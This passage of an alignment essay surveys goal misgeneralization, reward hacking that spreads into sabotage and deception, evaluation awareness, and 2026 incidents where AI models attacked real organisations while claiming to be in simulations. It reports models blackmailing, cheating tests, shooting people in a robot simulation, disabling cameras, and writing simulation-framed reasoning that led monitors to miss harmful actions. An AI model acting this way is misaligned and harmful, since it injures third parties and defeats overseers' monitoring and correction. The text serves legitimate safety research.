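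Better skills can even make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world will respond to its actions and a learned model of how much reward each outcome will bring. If the reward model is biased, a better model of the world helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal. A caretaker that wants green bars might wander about if it understands cities poorly, but might buy up every advertising screen if it understands them well.

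### Do goals and habits carry over?

An experiment with a simple video game called CoinRun showed that an agent's skills can carry over from training when its intended goal does not. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure skill. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles. Its only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right. Software can generate as many levels as the trainers want, and with enough levels and training time, agents came close to the best possible play on all of them.

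In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one its trainers intended. An agent that got stuck or ran into monsters would have lost its skills instead.

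To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One explanation assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward function $R$, and averages over the candidates:

$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$,

where $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$ is the weight that each candidate had beforehand. The rival explanation treats the agent as a device that follows some fixed policy without optimizing anything, and a similar sum over policies gives $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new setting while $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

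Langosco and colleagues calculated both sums in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that reliably walked to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The sums become too hard to compute in large environments, so for the video games the researchers had to infer the goal from what the agent did.

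| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right end | The coin can be anywhere | Ran to the right end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | A yellow line brings reward | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the yellow gem |
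| Keys and chests | Opening a chest uses up a key and brings reward; chests outnumber keys two to one | Keys outnumber chests two to one | Collected keys it had no use for |

In the maze with a line, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. This was an error only if the trainers wanted it to seek lines, and correct generalization if they wanted it to seek yellow things. Its training rewards were compatible with either goal, which is the kind of ambiguity that the underdetermination argument about the caretaker predicts. The agent resolved this ambiguity fairly consistently in favour of colour.

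The agent needed keys only to open chests, but it came to collect them for their own sake. Occasionally it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the top right corner of the screen, which displays pictures of the keys it already has. A caretaker that chased green lights in a city would be making a similar mistake.

#### Varying the coin's position

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents go for the coin far more reliably at test time, even though ignoring it in those levels would have reduced their reward by at most about 2%. Randomizing more levels helped further. These results suggest that breaking just a few of the village's hunger bars could change what the caretaker learned.

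Later work found that the unusual levels needn't cover every possible case. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level and then collected coins anywhere in the level. In the maze with cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped relying on its location. How much variation is enough therefore depends on the task, and trainers who don't know which shortcut an agent has taken may vary the wrong thing. CoinRun's levels already differed in layout and difficulty, but this hadn't helped because the coin was always in the same place.

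Another approach lets the agent keep learning after it has moved. *CoinRun* reports that an agent using ACE, the concept extrapolation algorithm, learned to pursue the coin after further training in the test levels without any information about reward. The company might do something similar by letting the caretaker explore the city before trusting it with a bank account. But an agent exploring a city would have to choose among many more plausible goals than the few CoinRun offers.

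A trained agent that always runs to the right may not have a single goal. The agents in these games consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. It assigned high values near the end of the level, and the coin made no clear difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

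The actor's apparent goal was to move right, while the critic valued being at the wall, and neither valued the coin. The methods for translating a utility function assume that the agent has one. If the caretaker's parts disagreed in this way, a company that found concern for people in one part could not be sure that this part would control where the vans went.

In most of these experiments, the agents met familiar objects in unfamiliar places or numbers. In the maze with a line, however, the red line and the yellow gem were both new to the agent. None of the games forced an agent to replace its concepts, so the results are evidence about how agents respond to unfamiliar inputs and only indirect evidence about ontological shift. They do confirm that reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns, even in a very simple world.

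#### What a model learns from cheating

Unlike the agents in the video games, which started with no knowledge, a language model begins reward training with concepts from human writing, and these can affect what it learns from a reward. Researchers have studied this with reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the trainers did not intend. On a programming task, for example, a model can end the test program early and make it report success before any test can fail.

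In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through extra training documents. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to these tricks, and it learned to cheat. Afterwards they tested it in situations where cheating on a programming test would gain it nothing.

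Besides learning a way to pass tests, the model began to reason about hiding its real goals from its developers and to cooperate with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Safety training based on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

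How far the misbehaviour spread depended on how the researchers described the cheating. In some training runs, the instructions said that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated at a rate of over 99%, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75–90% lower. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that a model learns from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and that training it to cheat against instructions strengthens the whole association. Training would have a narrower effect when cheating is permitted, because the model is no longer doing something wrong.

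Suppose the caretaker found that it could turn a bar green by tapping it. If the company had forbidden tapping but accidentally rewarded it, the caretaker might learn to deceive its employers. If the company had asked the caretaker to look for faults in the bars, the caretaker might learn only to tap bars. The caretaker's actions and rewards would be the same in both cases. For an agent with human concepts, what carries over can depend on which concept it applied to an act when the act was rewarded.

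It's less clear how general this result is. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four models from two openly available families, Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. Cheating spread to other behaviour, but inconsistently. The two Olmo models learned to cheat from training documents alone, while the two GPT-OSS models did so only when their instructions described the tricks.

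They measured the spread by averaging six tests. One of their worst models, a small Olmo model, scored 12.8%, but nearly 11 of those percentage points came from a single test, in which it framed a colleague 65% of the time. When they repeated the training with a different random seed, that rate fell to 39%. A control version of the same model, trained on tasks with no way to cheat, also behaved slightly worse after training. In two of the four models, the documents about cheating raised the score before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not found this.

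Golechha and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, with six versions of the instructions that ranged from forbidding the tricks to requesting them. The model learned to cheat under all six. Permission didn't clearly reduce the spread of misbehaviour, and versions with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two of the tests. This doesn't refute the Anthropic result, because the experiment used one small model and a training setting that discouraged it from changing much. Later runs suggested that more misbehaviour would have appeared without that setting. But a developer can't yet assume that calling an act acceptable will contain its effects in every model.

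Like the video games, these studies moved models to new situations without replacing their ontologies. The models understood programs, colleagues and monitoring throughout.

#### Refusals on a real robot

An agent might also lose a good habit when it moves to a new setting. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests mostly with text, and such requests take a different form when a model controls a robot. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes the RoboHarm test, which the company Robocurve published in September 2026. Robocurve asked models to use a pair of real robot arms for five dangerous tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a screwdriver in a toaster, heating a can of compressed air on a burner, placing a power bank in water, and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup.

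Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refused the doll task in all 20 trials, and once explained, "I’m not willing to have a real robot perform a stabbing motion." It refused none of the other 80 trials. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused two of its 100 trials, neither with the doll. It completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, and Fable completed 34 of 80.

These results suggest that refusals may carry over to a robot for some kinds of harm and not for others. But the doll task was the only one whose instructions named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so we can't tell which of these Fable responded to. We would also need to compare its answers to the same requests in text. If a model is willing to explain in text how to put a screwdriver in a toaster, then its willingness to do it with a robot arm doesn't show that a refusal failed to carry over.

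### Does the reality belief change conduct?

An agent can behave differently in tests without believing anything about them. Ngo and colleagues mention a 2001 experiment on digital organisms, small programs that evolve inside a computer. These programs evolved to detect when researchers were evaluating them, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards. Selection had favoured programs that responded to the signs of a test, much as reward might favour a caretaker that worked harder whenever an inspector visited the village.

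Language models can write down what they think about their situation, which gives researchers more to work with. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managed the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and also that he is having an affair, so it has an opportunity to blackmail him. In one version of the experiment, the instructions asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. The results were

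$P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{says "real"}) = 0.551$ and $P(\text{blackmail} \mid \text{says "test"}) = 0.065$.

The difference is large, but it's a correlation. The researchers didn't control whether the model believed the situation was real, so something else may have influenced both its stated belief and its actions. For example, a model that read the emails closely might be more likely to notice that the story was contrived, and also more likely to find an alternative to blackmail. The influence could also run the other way, since a model already inclined towards blackmail might describe the situation as real because this made its plan seem worthwhile.

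What the model writes may not be what guides it, either. Golechha and colleagues found that some of their models tried to solve a programming problem honestly in their written reasoning and then cheated in their answer. A model could similarly write "this is a test" and act on something else. To measure the effect of the belief, researchers need

$P(\text{blackmail} \mid do(\text{belief} = \text{real}))$,

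the probability of blackmail when they set the belief themselves. The $do$ has the same meaning here as in Wentworth's formula for an agent's choice of action.

Tim Hua and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*. They trained a model to add type hints, which are notes on the kind of data a piece of code handles, when it was in a test but not when it worked for real users. They then weakened the model's representation of being in a test by changing numbers inside the network as it ran. The model began to write code as if for real users, even when its input contained a sign it had learned to treat as proof of a test. This is good evidence that something like a reality belief can change a model's conduct. But the researchers had trained the model to behave differently in tests, and type hints are harmless, so the experiment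 doesn't show how much the belief matters in other models or for harmful behavior.

Prompts are a simpler way to influence a belief. Golechha and colleagues took an Olmo model that had learned to cheat and put one of 24 sentences at the start of its instructions. Sentences saying that it was in a test reduced its misbehaviour more than neutral sentences or requests to behave well did. Whenever the model explicitly mentioned the test in its written reasoning, it behaved acceptably. In a second model, which had never learned to cheat, sentences about tests or training increased misbehaviour by up to 1.9 percentage points. Golechha and colleagues are not confident in either effect, because the differences and samples were small and they tested only two models.

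#### The delivery robot

The clearest example of a physical setting comes from *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, November 2026), in which five models were put in control of a simulated delivery robot. At each step, the model received a picture from the robot's camera and chose how to use its tools, which included a gun. Its only instruction was to deliver a package, but something unexpected happened on the way.

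In one scene, a protester blocked the entrance to the warehouse. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued with the delivery. In another scene, the robot came across a man beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon fired at the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. The other three models (Astra 6.2, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) didn't shoot anyone in any run. Chance can't explain the contrast between these three models and GPT-5.6, but 30 runs per scene can't rule out rare shootings, since a model that shot someone 9% of the time would have about a 6% chance of shooting no one in 30 runs.

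A Romanian news report, *Cinci modele de inteligență artificială au primit un robot, un colet* (2026), describes 450 runs, 30 for each of the five models in each of three scenes. GPT-5.6 shot the attacker in 13 of its 30 runs. In the remaining scene, a vandal was painting graffiti, and no model shot him. But in three runs of that scene, GPT-5.6 entered a staff room, switched off the security cameras and removed limits on its own movement, none of which helped to deliver the package. When the researchers later asked GPT-5.6 about shooting the protester, it said that it had escalated the situation unnecessarily. Gemini defended shooting the attacker as the only morally justifiable action, but the researchers pointed out that it hadn't tried all its other options.

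The researchers also tested whether telling GPT-5.6 that it was in a simulation changed its behavior. According to the same report, it shot the attacker in 7 of 10 runs when asked only to deliver the package, and in 1 of 10 when told explicitly that it was in a simulation. If the statement had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The evidence for an effect is weaker when the comparison is with the main experiment, where the model shot the attacker in 13 of 30 runs. If those runs used the same instructions, chance would produce a rate as low as 1 in 10 about 6% of the time.

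The experiment tested the effect of a statement, and its effect on the model's beliefs is an inference. GPT-5.6 might already have suspected a simulation in the runs without the statement, because the pictures came from one. It might also have doubted the statement in the runs that included it. In a fuller test, the researchers would also tell the model in some runs that the robot and the people were real, and would check afterwards what it had believed.

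GPT-5.6 shot less often after learning that nobody was real. If it had avoided shooting only to protect real people, it should have shot more often. One explanation is that a model takes the word "simulation" as a sign that someone is testing it, and behaves as it expects the testers to want. The models in *Agentic Misalignment* and the Olmo model that had learned to cheat also behaved better when they mentioned a test or read about one. But believing that it is in a simulation could make a model behave worse when it thinks the exercise calls for an attack, as Claude's attacks on real organisations in 2026 illustrate.

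An experimenter could separate the effect of thinking a situation is simulated from the effect of thinking it is a test. The experimenter could tell a model either that the robot is real and inspectors will review its conduct, or that the robot is simulated and nobody will look at the results. If shootings depended on whether the model expected inspectors, the company should worry about what its caretaker would do in the city when it thought nobody was watching. If they depended on whether the model thought the people were real, the caretaker's moral attitude to simulated people would matter more.

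#### An experiment on ontological shift

Telling GPT-5.6 that its world is simulated changes its belief about whether that world is real, but doesn't require a new ontology, because the model already has the concept of a simulation. The other experiments don't force a change of ontology either. An agent that runs past a coin still encounters coins and walls, and a model that frames a colleague has the same concept of a colleague as before. ACE's further learning in the CoinRun levels is closest in form to what the caretaker would go through, because the agent learned about a changed world without any reward to guide it.

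A direct experiment could start with an agent that sees only hunger bars and learns to turn them green by delivering food. Researchers would check inside its network that it represented the bars but not the villagers separately. They would then let it watch a richer world, without reward, until it could predict what people did even when their bars were hidden or broken. Then they would offer it a choice between feeding a hungry person whose bar was green and painting a red bar green. A second agent would spend the same time watching the old village instead. If the two agents chose differently, the researchers would have some evidence that the new concepts had changed what the agent pursued. They could repeat the experiment with different random seeds to see whether the old attitude attached to the same new concept each time.

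## Real systems taken for simulated ones in 2026

In 2026, several AI models misjudged their situation outside any planned experiment. Anthropic had told four of its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They did have access, and during cybersecurity exercises they broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic then investigated what the models had believed about those systems and whether those beliefs had affected their actions.

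### What the models did

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents, involving six runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). A misconfiguration had left a route to the internet open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had noticed. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

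Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company, and when it couldn't solve the exercise as intended, it found the real company online and attacked it instead. In all four runs, it eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise because it was real.

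Claude Mythos 5 planned to publish malicious software in a public registry and wait for its fictional target to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." Then it convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the websites it visited, although they were genuine. It also took the 2026 date as proof that the environment was staged. It published the software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

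The remaining model was an internal one that Anthropic used for research. It lost contact with its target, looked for another and broke into a real company's system, which it assumed was simulated. Later it concluded that the system was real, and it stopped without anyone telling it to.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, and such exercises often contain realistic details, so it was arguably reasonable for the models to believe they were in a simulation. The newest of the three models had also behaved best, but Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents couldn't show that more advanced models respond better. The models had also faced different targets in different exercises.

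### Anthropic's reassessment

By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both its security and the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It now suspected the models of motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also advised testers to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If a model discovers that it does have access, the second wording gives it no rule against using it.

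On 9 September, Anthropic reported further findings. In August it had found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into someone else's machine, which it took to be part of the exercise.

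Anthropic now described two forms of misalignment in the incidents. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interpreted evidence in whatever way justified its actions. The other was recklessness, in which a model kept trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed, because it had based those claims on the models' own statements.

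### Three explanations

The models may have had sound values and acted as they did only because they falsely believed no real people were involved. Or they may have accepted weak reasons to think their targets were simulated because this let them continue the task. They may also have had a habit of treating everything they could reach as part of the exercise, whether or not it was real.

Suppose the company moves the caretaker to the city but forgets to delete the instruction saying it is in the village. The caretaker walks into a shop and takes all the bread. If it has sound values and a false belief, it would have paid if it had known the shopkeeper was real. If it has distorted its belief, it sees the shopkeeper's family photographs and decides that the village has become more detailed. If it acts from habit, it treats the shop as another granary without considering who owns the bread.

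The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Experiment | Sound values, false belief | Belief bent to suit the task | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model clearer signs that its target is real | It attacks less | It explains them away and continues | Little change |
| Show the same signs to a copy without the task | The copy reads them the same way | The copy more often reads them as real | The copy reads them the same way |
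| Tell the model that the owner forbids access | Little change while it thinks the owner is simulated | It looks for a way round | It attacks less |

There is also a limit to what a false belief can excuse. Let $r$ be the probability a model gives to its target being real, $H$ the harm of attacking a real target, and $B$ the benefit of capturing the flag. A model with sound values should continue only if

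$rH < B$.

Capturing the flag in an exercise is worth very little. If breaking into a real organisation is 1,000 times as bad as capturing the flag is good, the model should go ahead only if the probability that the target is real is below about 0.1%. Anthropic stopped the transcript at one point and asked Mythos 5 for this probability, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

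### Testing the explanations on Mythos 5

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had seen during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system, so the model was able to recognise the evidence. During the incident, however, it had clearly described what it saw as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The real websites and businesses it encountered showed several of the signs by which Soares thought an AI would recognise reality, but the model described these signs as marks of an elaborate simulation.

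Anthropic also replayed the run from chosen points with altered evidence. In replays starting just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, clearer signs that the target was real raised the share in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, roughly the same rate as without the clearer signs. If both figures come from the same replays, the model said the target might be real and acted anyway in at least 33% of them. This is hard to explain as sound values combined with a false belief that the target was simulated, although saying the target might be real is weaker than saying it is.

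When a line in the evidence explicitly stated that the model had reached a live machine on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the software by the original route, though in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead. So the model's belief about whether the system was real did affect its behavior once it could no longer explain the evidence away. That fits motivated reasoning better than indifference, because an agent that didn't care about real victims would not have needed an excuse.

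The excuse also seems to have grown stronger as the run went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model chose its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, at about action 1,400. Telling the model that its answer was a private note the operators wouldn't read raised the rate of such admissions from 13% to 27%.

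But a belief can become biased without a motive. A language model tends to continue a text in the same vein, and after hundreds of lines about a simulation, another one is likely. The copies that read the evidence correctly had neither a task nor such a text in front of them, so either could explain the difference. A further experiment, in which Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, shows how strong this momentum was. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns had come in between. To separate a motive from momentum, researchers could give a model the same long record, remove its reason to continue, and see whether it still read new evidence as simulated.

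Anthropic also used a tool that translates the network's activity into sentences. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the tool produced a description indicating that the environment was real. This might mean the model had doubts it didn't write down. However, the tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

### The other three models

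The research model did more to find out where it was. It reasoned at length about tests of the internet, and some of the results were truly confusing, such as replies that came implausibly fast. Even so, its interpretation of them was lopsided. According to Anthropic, it took 31% of this evidence as a sign that its environment was real, while a separate copy took 66% that way. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

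The model's decision to stop, which had looked encouraging in July, was partly luck. In replays of up to ten actions from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely. Its belief about whether the company was real still had a large effect on its behaviour. The model always stopped when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never stopped when the statement was that the internet was simulated. It therefore seems to have held a biased belief but behaved fairly well once that belief was corrected.

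When Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end a broken task without a penalty, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its target in every replay. Designers who give an agent no acceptable way to fail may be encouraging it to form whatever beliefs let it continue.

Opus 4.7 fits the habit explanation best. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that its target was a real company, and 75% of the time that it had permission to be there. When Anthropic inserted a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still acted against the company's system in 67% of replays, compared with 69% without it. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reads. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The model hardly ever raised the question of permission unprompted, but when Anthropic asked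 who had given permission, it always conceded that nobody had.

The early version of Opus 4.6 was similar. It never described its surroundings as simulated, and 87% of its reasoning passages treated the machines it attacked as belonging to the exercise. In these two cases, teaching the model to tell real systems from simulated ones would not have helped much, because it needed to ask whose systems they were.

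### What training may have contributed

Anthropic also looked in the training process for the origin of these tendencies. Developers train models like Mythos 5 largely in simulated environments, including imitation websites and office software. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying the environment was simulated. For example, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, saying it was in a sandbox anyway.

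In those episodes it was right about being in a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models trained this way may tend to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. This is the closest the incidents come to showing an attitude that an agent learned in a simulation and took into the real world. The attitude permits harm on the grounds that nobody here is real. A caretaker that had learned to knock villagers aside on its way to the granary, because they were only software, might do the same to people in a city it mistook for another simulated village.

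The evidence for this origin is limited. In the group of tasks where the behaviour was most common, it fell from 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes during training, so reward doesn't seem to have strengthened it. Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause.

### A test with intended internet access

From 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access so that they could find tools as a real attacker would. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that agents took 19 actions against real targets across 10 of the attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

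In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried unsuccessfully to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the model first ruled out one method because it would cause real-world harm, then went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation. Eventually it wrote, "This is happening on real GitHub, so the consequences are genuine," and continued.

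The July explanation doesn't apply here, because nobody had told Mythos 5 that this internet was closed. But the network it had to attack was simulated, so it still had to judge where the simulation ended. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI's researchers didn't yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

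Anthropic and AISI each published an analysis on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed one transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack on the project in 83% of replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13%.

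AISI's researchers rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and ran it again. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* adds that the rate of attacks didn't fall when the researchers specified that the target was a real person outside the test.

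This seems to conflict with Anthropic's September experiment, where one plain sentence stopped the original attack completely. The position of the sentence may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put it immediately before the model's decision, and reminders in Anthropic's experiment lost much of their effect within three turns. The AISI runs were also simulated, so a model that privately doubted the researchers' statement would have been right. But neither point explains why a model would say that an attack would harm real people and then carry it out. These cases are strong evidence against the explanation that the model has sound values and a false belief, unless its answers to direct questions have little to do with what guides its actions.

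For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors. In Anthropic's September tests, one of the company's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the registry incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the incident as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

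### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted area. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. The newer models did this less often, and when they did, they were less likely to do serious harm.

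Anthropic credits training for at least some of the improvement. It now uses more training environments in which the task is impossible and the only rewarded response is to accept failure. It left early versions of these out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. To test their effect, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of such environments. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

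Newer models may instead behave well because they are better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which possibility explains the difference. The comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 doesn't settle this, because Anthropic measured both in simulated tests. Extra training might have taught a model to recognise such tests, or to behave better whether or not it recognised them.

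In Anthropic's results, the harmful runs were the ones in which the models thought something was fake. Awareness of a test could still improve conduct, because the delivery-robot experiment suggested that thinking "nobody here is real" is different from thinking "someone is judging me". The second thought gives a model a reason to be careful, rather than an excuse. A newer model might have that thought more often without writing it down.

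Replays of the real incidents partly answer this, because the evidence in those transcripts came from the real internet. In replays of the point where Mythos 5 chose its plan, Mythos 5 declined to go ahead about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85%, and Opus 5 every time. But Opus 5 almost never declined on the research model's transcript. Each replay also covered only one turn and began with another model's actions. A better experiment would weaken a model's internal representation of being in a test, as Hua and colleagues did in their work on type hints, and then compare old and new models. If the newer ones still behaved better, test awareness could hardly be the whole explanation.

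Most of these figures come from the company that made the models, which relied heavily on other AI models to grade the results, so an outside check matters. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* that Anthropic had engaged METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received the same access to internal systems as Anthropic employees.

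### Why this was not an ontological shift

The models in these incidents already had every concept they needed. They knew what the internet, a company and a simulation were, and they could describe the difference between attacking a real registry and a copy of one. Mythos 5 and the research model mistook real things for simulated ones. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real and was wrong only about whether the exercise included it.

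Their inputs and actions didn't change either, since they read text and issued commands on both the simulated network and the real internet. The goal "retrieve the flag" also meant the same thing in both, so De Blanc's translation problem never arose.

Correcting this kind of mistake takes information but no new concepts. One sentence turned Mythos 5 away from its original plan, at least for the next few turns, whereas the village caretaker would need much more than a sentence to learn what money is or why some people skip meals on purpose. But a caretaker with an excellent concept of a person could still make the models' mistake. If it decided that everyone in the city was part of the exercise, it could take bread from real people while knowing what hunger would do to them if they were real.
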